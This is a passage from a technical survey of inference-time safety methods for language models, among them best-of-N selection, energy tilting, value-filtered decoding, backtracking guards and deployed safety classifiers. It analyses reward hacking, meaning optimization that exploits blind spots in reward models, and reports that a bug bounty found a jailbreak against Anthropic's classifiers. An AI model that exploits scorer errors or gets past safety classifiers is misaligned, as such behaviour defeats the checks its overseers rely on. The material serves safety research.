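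Average quality is highest at 31 draws, so a developer who tunes N for average quality would choose that setting, even though harmful outputs are by then 31 times as common as in the base model. The harmful share matters more for safety, and in this example it rises from the second draw onward.

Sampling correctly from the target distribution doesn't avoid the problem. If the harmless responses all have the same energy and the harmful ones are 5 nats lower, the harmful ones make up 13% of the target at β = 1 and 96% at β = 2.

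Random noise in the scores is less dangerous. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 draws has a score 3.5 above the average but a quality only 1.8 above it. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the most. Quality still improves with more draws, but more slowly than the score does. It falls only if the errors get worse among the top scores, as they do in a blind spot.

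### The theory of the turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how true quality changes as a decoder optimizes an imperfect score. Their theory gives each of the base model's responses a rank u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. It requires that the scores have no ties, that true quality is bounded, and that turning up the decoder's setting shifts probability toward higher ranks in a regular way. Best-of-N meets this last condition. Its density over u is N × u^(N−1), and the derivative of the density's logarithm with respect to N is 1/N + log u. Raising N therefore moves probability from ranks below exp(−1/N) to ranks above it.

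Their main theorem is that average true quality then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, steady decline, improvement followed by decline (reward hacking), and decline followed by improvement.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the only acceptable responses are those ranked between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.99 and 0.995. This meets all the conditions, and best-of-N returns an acceptable response with probability

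0.6^N − 0.4^N + 0.995^N − 0.99^N

The value is 20.5% for one draw, 21.0% for two, 5.3% for ten, 24.0% for 100 and 0.7% for 1,000, so it changes direction three times. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N, the number of draws. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once from the lowest-scoring response to the highest. That is a reasonable guess for many scorers, but a scorer that misjudges several separate kinds of response could violate this condition. A developer who sees one peak therefore can't assume it is the only one.

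The experiments are consistent with the simpler account. In the first experiment, the researchers drew 60,000 responses to one prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and deliberately made the score wrong, so that true quality fell as the score rose among the top responses. As the number of draws grew, the quality of best-of-N's selections rose and then fell. When only the top 5% of responses had wrong scores, well-tuned importance resampling achieved about 10% higher average quality than best-of-N from about 50 draws onward.

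In the second, a large reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality. The researchers trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of the large model's preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong in some runs. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True quality again rose and then fell in some runs. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the large model's from the start, and the best choice was not to optimize at all. The errors here arose naturally, but "true" quality was still a reward model's score, which may have errors of its own.

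### Limiting and hedging the search

The simplest repair is to limit how far the target distribution may move from the base model, but even a small KL divergence can make a rare kind of response much more common. If 0.1% of the base model's responses are harmful, a distribution within 0.1 nats of it can produce harmful responses up to 3.7% of the time, and one within 1 nat can do so up to 22% of the time. These are worst cases, but a search moves toward them when the scorer mistakenly favors harmful responses.

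Khalaf and colleagues instead tune the decoder to the peak of true quality, which they call hedging. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both the score and a trusted judgment, and it solves for the setting at which further optimization stops helping. For sampling from the target distribution, the condition is simple. Differentiating the average true quality with respect to β gives

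change in average quality per unit of β = −Cov(quality, energy)

where the covariance is over responses sampled at the current strength. Raising the strength helps as long as, among the current outputs, lower energy still goes with higher quality. Importance resampling has two settings, the number of draws and the strength, which can be hard to choose together. The researchers therefore also propose a method with only one setting, the mean of a Poisson variable: draw one more response than the variable's value, and return the best. If the energy is the response's rank, this comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL divergence for the same average score.

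Hedging needs trusted judgments, and a setting that works for one kind of scoring error may not work for another. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested importance resampling at four strengths, with 75 candidate robot actions. No single strength was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the benefit modest.

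Another approach lowers the score of responses that the scorer can't judge reliably. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes reward hacking to responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. It argues that earlier methods that favored familiar responses were too conservative because they also rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual. Its method, caution, kept improving as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined. But a penalty for unfamiliarity can't correct a scorer's confident errors on familiar text.

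### Ensembles and energy-based reward models

Averaging several scorers, or using the worst score among them, should help if they make different mistakes, but scorers trained on the same data often make similar ones. The five guard models in Feng and colleagues' benchmark had highly correlated outputs, and together they caught slightly fewer new failures than one alone. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) reports that ensembles of three small reward models improved accuracy on harmlessness by at most 1.3 points, and all of them lost accuracy on helpfulness.

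Lochab and Zhang propose a different use of energy. Their energy function doesn't score text. It judges whether a reward r is plausible for a given response, and then corrects the reward:

1. Take a trained reward model, and discard the preference pairs that it ranks differently from the human annotators (about a quarter).
2. For each remaining response, record the reward and the model's internal summary of the text.
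3. Train a small network with a version of NCE to give low energy to the recorded reward, after adding a little noise, and higher energy to 768 random alternatives.
4. For a new response, start from the original reward and follow the energy's gradient for up to 50 steps toward a more plausible one. If the original lies outside the range from −2 to 2, start from a random point inside it.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better response, before and after the correction.

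| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44 million parameters | 52.1 → 58.1 | 48.6 → 53.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 50.2 → 52.6 | 43.9 → 47.4 |
| 2.6 billion | 51.7 → 53.5 | 45.1 → 48.9 |
| 8 billion (Skywork) | 72.39 → 72.43 | 76.4 → 77.0 |

The six-point gain on harmlessness comes from a model that was barely better than guessing. On the only strong reward model in the table, the gain is 0.04 points, or about three of 7,064 pairs. The method may therefore mainly improve weak scorers.

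The correction seems to limit inflated scores. In one example, the original model gave 10.6 to a speech arguing that one gender is superior and 7.1 to a polite refusal, and the correction changed these to 0.5 and 6.5. Both original rewards were outside the range, so the correction started from random points. This must happen often, because the smallest model's rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2.3, which puts about 40% of them outside the range if they roughly follow a bell curve.

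Lochab and Zhang also used the corrected rewards for 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured quality with a larger reward model. Quality peaked higher and began to fall later than with the original rewards or the ensembles, but it eventually fell with every method. A strong KL penalty narrowed the differences between methods. The correction delays overoptimization, which is useful if someone is checking for it, but doesn't make it safe to optimize indefinitely.

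### The errors that current reward models make

Such blind spots are common in public reward models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Each pair has a good response and a flawed one of similar length and structure. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good answers, a language model rewrote each with one specific flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The other pairs come from an existing test of general instructions.

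The researchers tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. On average, the models preferred the good response 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, but each fell below 70% on at least one pattern. The lowest score was for "hedge stripping", in which the flawed response leaves out a necessary caveat. A 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response in only 21.4% of these pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter model did so in 40%. The largest model came only third.

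Because the paired responses have similar lengths, a preference for longer text can't explain most of these errors. A scorer that favors answers without caveats is a serious safety problem, because a decoder that optimized its scores would tend to remove warnings, and the scores would improve as a result. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a base model would write such answers, so it can't be used to predict how often a decoder would return them.

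Liu and colleagues also propose a repair, HARVE, that needs no training. These reward models compute the score as w · h, where h is a vector summarizing the response and w is a fixed vector of weights. For each pattern it repairs, HARVE takes the example pairs that the model gets wrong and averages the difference in h between the flawed and the good response. It then subtracts from w its component along these directions, or somewhat more than that if this works better on a development set.

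On the targeted patterns, accuracy rose by 15 to 36 points, more than with fine-tuning on the same examples. On the other patterns, it rose for five models and fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points for three. The repair works for flaws that someone has already found and collected examples of. The researchers didn't test it under optimization, where a decoder could exploit another flaw.

### A procedure for detecting failure

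None of these repairs removes the need to check the decoder's own outputs. A reasonable test has five steps.

1. **Choose a held-out judge.** It should differ from the energy function in its training data and labels, not just in its random starting point, and people should read a sample of the cases where the two disagree. In the 2020 experiments, a detector trained on text from other generators mistook 17.8% of the base model's outputs for human writing and 31.8% of the residual model's. This was better evidence of improvement than the energy itself could give.

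2. **Sweep the strength.** Start at β = 0 or N = 1 and go well beyond the planned setting. At each setting, record the average energy, the judge's harmful rate and the false refusal rate. If the energy keeps falling while the harmful rate rises, the decoder is exploiting errors. Since quality can turn more than once, the sweep shouldn't stop at the first peak. For best-of-N, one pool of M scored responses per prompt is enough for the whole sweep. The response with the i-th lowest energy wins with probability C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of 10,000, the 44 lowest-energy responses account for 99% of the outputs at N = 1,000, so the judge needs to read only those.

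3. **Audit the lowest energies.** People should read the best-scoring responses in the pool, since these are the ones a stronger search would return. In the blind-spot example, the ten lowest-energy responses out of 10,000 would nearly all be harmful. Someone who read responses at random would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one. For a decoder that uses gradients, the audit should cover its own outputs at high strength, because they may not resemble anything in the pool.

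4. **Test new inputs in groups.** Each language, topic and type of attack needs both harmful and harmless examples. With only harmless ones, a scorer that passes everything looks perfect.

5. **Set the strength by the harmful rate, then check it with a fresh judge.** Average quality can still be rising when harmful outputs are already much more common than in the base model. Choosing the setting with the best result from a judge is also a mild form of optimization against that judge, so the final measurement should come from people or a model that played no part in the choice.

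## Comparing energies with classifiers and reward models

Most of the learned energies in these experiments were classifiers or reward models. Each assigns a number to a prompt and a response, so any of them can serve as E in the target distribution. They differ in their training data and in how reliably their scores can be read as probabilities. Some systems use the scores to block a response, while others use them to choose among several responses or to reweight those responses.

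### The formal overlap

The negative log of a classifier's safe probability is an energy, and so is a reward with its sign reversed. The overlap extends to training. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after a person or another model has marked the better one. They fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that response yw beats response yl as

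P(yw beats yl | x) = exp(r(x, yw)) / (exp(r(x, yw)) + exp(r(x, yl)))

With E = −r, the negative log of this probability is the ranking loss for one positive and one negative. But the same loss leads to different energies because the data differ. Noise-contrastive estimation with human-written positives penalizes anything the base model does more often than the writers, even if it is harmless. In a preference pair, both responses can come from the same model, and the annotator chooses which one is the positive, so a habit that annotators don't mind gets no penalty.

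Preference data are limited for safety because they only rank responses. When both responses in a pair are dangerous, the reward model learns which is better but not that both are unacceptable. A classifier trained on responses individually labeled safe or unsafe does learn this.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate scorer. It relies on the fact that the target distribution q already contains the energy: −E(x, y) equals (1/β) × log(q(y | x) / p0(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, and putting the model being trained, π, in place of q gives the loss

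−log σ( (1/β) × [log(π(yw | x) / p0(yw | x)) − log(π(yl | x) / p0(yl | x))] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Dai and Du classify this as contrastive energy learning. Each update lowers the implied energy of the preferred response and raises that of the rejected one, and the update is larger the worse the current model ranks the pair.

Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability and annotators prefer one of them 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. At the optimum, DPO with strength β makes the preferred response 9^β times as likely as the other. That is 9 times at β = 1 and about 3.5 billion times at β = 10 (written as 0.1 in papers that use β for the inverse). The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so a model can make both responses 100 times less likely without raising the loss. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may not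 appear in the data.

### One score, several uses

Suppose the base model has three possible answers to a prompt, and a well-calibrated classifier gives them probabilities of being safe of 0.99, 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows what the user receives when the system applies this classifier in different ways. The last column is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer.

| Use of the score | Answer at 0.99 | Answer at 0.7 | Answer at 0.1 | Refusal | Unsafe |
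| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | 18.6% |
| Block below 0.3 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Threshold at 0.3, then redraw | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | – | 10.7% |
| Tilt by −log P(safe), β = 1 | 73.0% | 25.8% | 1.2% | – | 9.6% |
| Best-of-4 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.01% | – | 1.7% |

Blocking and thresholding treat the answers scored 0.99 and 0.7 alike. Tilting multiplies the base model's probability by exp(−βE), so it distinguishes the two answers in proportion to their scores. Best-of-4 is the safest here, but it would suppress the middle answer just as strongly if that answer scored 0.98.

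These uses also require different properties of the score. Suppose another classifier outputs the cube of the true probability, so that 0.7 becomes 0.343. The order of the answers is unchanged, so best-of-4 returns the same results, and so does blocking once the developer lowers the threshold to 0.027. But the energy −log P(safe) triples, which is equivalent to tripling β, and the first answer's share under tilting rises from 73% to 85%. Selection requires only a correct ranking within one prompt, which is all a raw reward model provides. Blocking requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and tilting requires accurate values.

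Blocking is also the only one of these uses that can end in a refusal when all of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe.

### Value-filtered decoding

The closest head-to-head test of thresholding and tilting comes from Einbinder and colleagues, who apply both to single tokens with the same learned score. The score estimates V, the probability that the base model would finish the current text safely. This is the lookahead term for a hard constraint. Their method, value-filtered decoding, works as follows:

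1. Draw the next token from the base model and estimate V for the text that includes it.
2. If V is at least a threshold c, keep the token.
3. Otherwise draw up to 39 more candidates and keep the first that passes.
4. If none passes, keep the candidate with the highest V.

Apart from the last step, this samples from the base model's next-token distribution with the failing tokens removed. That distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's of any distribution that avoids those tokens.

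The exponential tilt instead multiplies each token's probability by exp(βV). ARGS adds w × V to the probability of each of the most likely tokens and picks the token with the highest total. None of these is the exact next-token rule, which multiplies the probability by V itself. The rules give different results in the earlier example, where the base model chooses A 90% of the time, 10% of its continuations from A comply, and all of those from B comply.

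| Rule | Probability of A |
| --- | --- |
| Exact rule | 47% |
| Threshold, c = 0.05 | 90% |
| Threshold, c = 0.3 | 0% |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 79% |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 0.1% |
| ARGS, w = 0.5 | 100% |
| ARGS, w = 1 | 0% |

A tilt with β = 2.56 would match the exact rule here, but the β needed to match it changes from token to token.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with exact values never lowers the probability of a safe response and keeps it at or above c. Their definitions also imply the stronger result that any positive threshold excludes every unsafe response, because V is either 0 or 1 once the response is complete. With exact values, c would therefore only determine how early the filter intervenes. Unsafe responses get through because the estimates are wrong or because no candidate passed.

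### The bound on disturbed safe responses

The main attraction of the threshold is a limit on unnecessary interventions. A safe response counts as disturbed if V falls below c at any point while the base model writes it. To bound how often this happens, let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, and consider the ratio

S = [(1 − V) / V] × [p / (1 − p)]

By Bayes' rule, S is the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1. Among safe responses, its expected value after the next token always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality says that such a quantity, if it is never negative, reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. V falls below c exactly when S exceeds [(1 − c) / c] × [p / (1 − p)], so

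share of safe responses disturbed ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If every prompt has p = 0.95 and c = 0.3, the bound is 0.429 × 0.0526, or about 2.3%. When p varies, the bound uses the average of (1 − p) / p over safe responses. Prompts with a higher p supply more of those responses, so this average equals the overall odds of an unsafe response. The 2.3% bound therefore also holds when p averages 0.95 across prompts, but it doesn't hold for each prompt separately. On a prompt with p = 0.3, the bound at the same threshold is 100%.

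The proof assumes exact values. With a learned estimate, S no longer behaves like a fair game, and the bound can fail. Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by recalibrating the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that makes no assumptions about the estimate's accuracy. They collect safe responses from the base model and record the lowest estimated value in each. They choose the highest threshold that would disturb no more than the permitted share of these responses, less a small correction. With 860 safe responses and a 5% target, the threshold can disturb at most 42.

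This works for any estimate, but a poor estimate requires a low threshold, which catches fewer harmful responses. The calibration responses must also resemble the ones the system will see in use, so a threshold calibrated on English prompts has no guarantee on Swahili ones. Neither version of the guarantee limits how many unsafe responses get through.

### Sensitivity to score errors

Einbinder and colleagues show that if every estimate of V is within η of the true value, the total variation distance between the tilt's intended and actual next-token distributions is at most tanh(βη/2). At β = 10 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.46. In the worst case, the estimates are 0.1 too high for a group of tokens that should have 27% of the probability and 0.1 too low for all others, so the group gets 73% instead.

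With a threshold, an error matters only if it moves a token's value across c. Suppose tokens holding 90% of the base model's probability should pass. Tokens less than 0.1 above c hold 5% of the total probability, and tokens less than 0.1 below c hold another 5%. Errors of the same size then shift the distribution by at most 0.056. But if all the acceptable tokens are just above c, errors can exclude them all, and the shift can reach 1. The threshold is more robust only when few tokens have values near c. A weak tilt is also robust, with a bound of 0.05 at β = 1.

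In Einbinder and colleagues' simulation with 50 tokens, the threshold rule chose safer tokens on average than the tilt in all twenty settings listed. They set the tilt's strength so that its average estimated value equaled c, whereas the threshold requires every token to reach c. The threshold rule would therefore choose safer tokens on average even with perfect scores. Random errors barely changed the difference, so the simulation provides little evidence about robustness.

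### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three small open models, including Mistral-7B. They trained a small network on the model's internal activations to estimate V, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each. Llama-3.1-8B labeled these responses as safe or unsafe. They used the same network for every competing method. The table gives results on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Standard errors are one to four percentage points. Without a filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

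| Target for disturbed safe responses | Identical to base model's response | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

Recalibration kept the measured rate of disturbed safe responses close to the target, but at the 5% target, harmlessness stayed the same. About 17 in every 100 responses changed, and at most about 4 of those could have been safe, so the filter must have changed roughly 12 or 13 of the 16 unsafe ones. The unchanged harmlessness suggests that the replacements were mostly unsafe too. A low threshold allows this because the filter accepts any continuation with a modest chance of ending safely. In one example, the base model declines to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail,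 but the filtered version starts to describe one. Raising harmlessness by about ten points required disturbing up to 45% of safe responses.

The tilt, ARGS and the related method CARDS changed every response. Value-filtered decoding stayed much closer to the base model and had the best trade-off between safety and similarity. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about the same as the others', with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The judge counted compliance with a criminal request as helpful, so part of the fall in helpfulness from 50% to 42% is what a safety filter should cause.

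The researchers also added random noise to the estimates and compared the threshold with a tilt of strength 0.2. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses with no noise and with the most noise.

| Dataset | Threshold, no noise | Threshold, most noise | Tilt, no noise | Tilt, most noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
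| BeaverTails | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The threshold did better than the tilt in 14 of 15 comparisons across all noise levels. However, it was already ahead without noise, and on two of the three datasets noise reduced its performance more than the tilt's. The tilt's strength of 0.2 was the weakest setting tried and can change the relative probability of two tokens by at most 22%, so errors in V have little effect on it. The test shows that the threshold tolerates noise, but not that it does so better than a tilt of comparable effect.

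The estimates ranked responses well but were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. At least part of this error comes from the training loss, which gave unsafe examples a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. If a response had an 86% chance of being safe, that weighting alone would lower its estimate to about 72%. A developer who wanted to tilt by −log V would have to correct the estimates first. The same Llama judge supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so its mistakes don't show up in the results. After adjusting the judge's instructions to improve agreement, the researchers agreed with it on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280 responses.

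### Deployed safety classifiers

Among these scorers, blocking classifiers have the most evidence from real use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which uses one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier runs while the model is writing. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful and permitted kinds of content, and used it to generate synthetic training examples. When the policy changes, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples. Anthropic also used large pools of harmless inputs and outputs in training to keep false alarms low.

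The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work across many harmful questions. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a public bug bounty found one. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Best-of-2 adds far more computation, since it doubles the amount needed for generation.

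*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its main classifier reads each response together with the whole conversation, because the earlier output classifier could miss harm that was visible only in context. To save computation, the system uses a cascade, in which classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Some of the screening classifiers are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the language model's activations.

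The cascade needs a fortieth of the computation required to run the full-context classifier on everything. For example, if the first stage uses 0.5% as much computation as the full-context classifier, the cascade can escalate 2% of traffic within that budget. If the first stage misses 5% of attacks, however, those attacks never reach the full-context classifier, so the system cannot catch them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object detector that rejected most negative examples with little computation. It also cites earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more computation than the probe alone.

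The new system refused 0.05% of requests in production traffic. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which was an increase in refusals of harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strict definition of a successful attack, since one that obtained seven answers wouldn't count. Outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested various versions of the system.

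These numbers are much better than those of the decoders, but a blocking classifier has a different task. It only has to recognize harm, and the system can always fall back on a refusal. The classifier also sees only one response per request, so the system doesn't search for responses that it wrongly accepts, and that kind of search is what causes reward hacking. Attackers do search for such responses, so the hours of adversarial testing matter more than accuracy on ordinary prompts. As Einbinder and colleagues point out, though, blocking a response doesn't determine what the model should write instead.

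### Backtracking when a claim looks unsafe

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, turn a blocking classifier into a decoder. Their method scores the response after each claim, roughly a sentence, with an existing guard model:

1. Let the base model write until a full stop or line break is likely and the claim has reached a minimum length.
2. Score the response so far with the guard model.
3. If the margin between the safe and unsafe categories is large enough, keep the claim and continue.
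4. Otherwise delete that claim and write it again.
5. If the decoder makes too many attempts, disturb the model's stored activations with noise or masking to get more varied text.

According to the paper's theorem, the output without step 5 follows the base model's distribution restricted to responses that the guard model accepts. The theorem assumes that if the guard model rejects a partial response, it also rejects every continuation. This assumption rules out responses that quote bad advice and then correct it.

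Even under this assumption, the theorem does not hold in general. Let A and B be opening claims that the guard model accepts, with the same probabilities as before. Once the decoder has generated A, it keeps it and rewrites the next claim until one passes, so 90% of its outputs begin with A instead of the correct 47%. Masking causes the same error with individual tokens instead of whole claims. Restarting the whole response after each rejection would be exact, but it would take as much computation as rejection sampling.

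Kang and colleagues compute the paper's risk bounds without using that theorem. They run the decoder on a calibration set, average the guard model's unsafe probability, and compute an upper bound on the true average. For example, if the measured risk is zero on 300 calibration prompts, the bound is about 1% with 95% confidence. They can also test many settings and keep those whose average risk is below a chosen limit. In their experiments with a 10% limit, every setting stayed below it.

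The experiments tested two Llama models on harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. The method had the lowest risk of those compared, including best-of-10. It took about 7 seconds per request, or less than 5 with caching, compared with more than 40 for best-of-10. Risk here means the guard model's score, so the limits on risk don't cover harmful text that the guard model wrongly accepts. The limits also apply only to prompts like those in the calibration set, so a new attack would need a new calibration.

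### Staying close to a trusted model

*Anchored Decoding* avoids scoring the text's content altogether. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, want to stop a capable model from reproducing copyrighted books. They pair it with a smaller model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and require the output to stay close to this trusted model. At each token, the decoder samples from

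p(token) ∝ p_trusted(token)^w × p_capable(token)^(1 − w)

where w is between 0 and 1. This equals the capable model tilted by the energy log(p_capable / p_trusted) at strength w, so a token counts as risky if the capable model finds it much more likely than the trusted model does. The decoder picks the smallest w that keeps the KL divergence from the trusted model within a budget for that token.

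The KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so limiting the divergence at every token keeps the response within a total budget K. Tokens on which the models agree use little of this budget, and the decoder saves the rest for later tokens. It starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized, for example if it is the first line of a famous novel.

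In tests on 16 copyrighted novels and six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the capable model's excess copying relative to the trusted model. The text remained nearly as fluent and factual as the capable model's. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1.8-billion-parameter trusted one, generation took about 1.1 times as long. The two models normally need the same vocabulary, but He and colleagues also provide a byte-level version without this requirement.

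The guarantee can be weak for long outputs. A budget of 0.1 nats per token allows 20 nats over 200 tokens, which is enough for a model to reproduce one particular passage every time, even if the trusted model would write it only twice in a billion attempts. He et al. show that the method can instead use a stricter divergence, which limits how much more likely any single output can become.

The smaller model's training data give a clear reason to trust it on copyright. There is no equally obvious model to trust for general safety. A model trained on openly licensed text can still write insults or dangerous advice, and the decoder would then stay close to those too.

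### Choosing a method

A developer can combine these methods. A blocking classifier can check the output of any decoder, preferably using a different scorer from the decoder's. Fine-tuning can also prepare a model for selection. Dai and Du describe training that maximizes the quality of the response that best-of-N will return, rather than of every response. Only one of the N responses then has to be good, so the model can keep more variety.

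| Method | Conditions that favor it | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | The harm is severe, a refusal is acceptable, attackers adapt, and scores mean the same on every prompt | False refusals, and no alternative answer |
| Thresholding | The base model is usually safe, its safe answers should stay unchanged, and the developer can calibrate on realistic prompts | Errors near the threshold, and little safety gain at cautious settings |
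| Tilting | The rule is a matter of degree, the scores are well calibrated, and the developer wants to control the KL divergence | Errors that grow with the strength, and unsafe answers where nearly all candidates are unsafe |
| Selection | The model is available only as text, good answers are common, and the score ranks answers to the same prompt reliably | Reward hacking as the number of draws grows |
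| Fine-tuning | The rule is stable, traffic is heavy, and the developer can train the model | Rare failures that training never samples, and retraining after every change |
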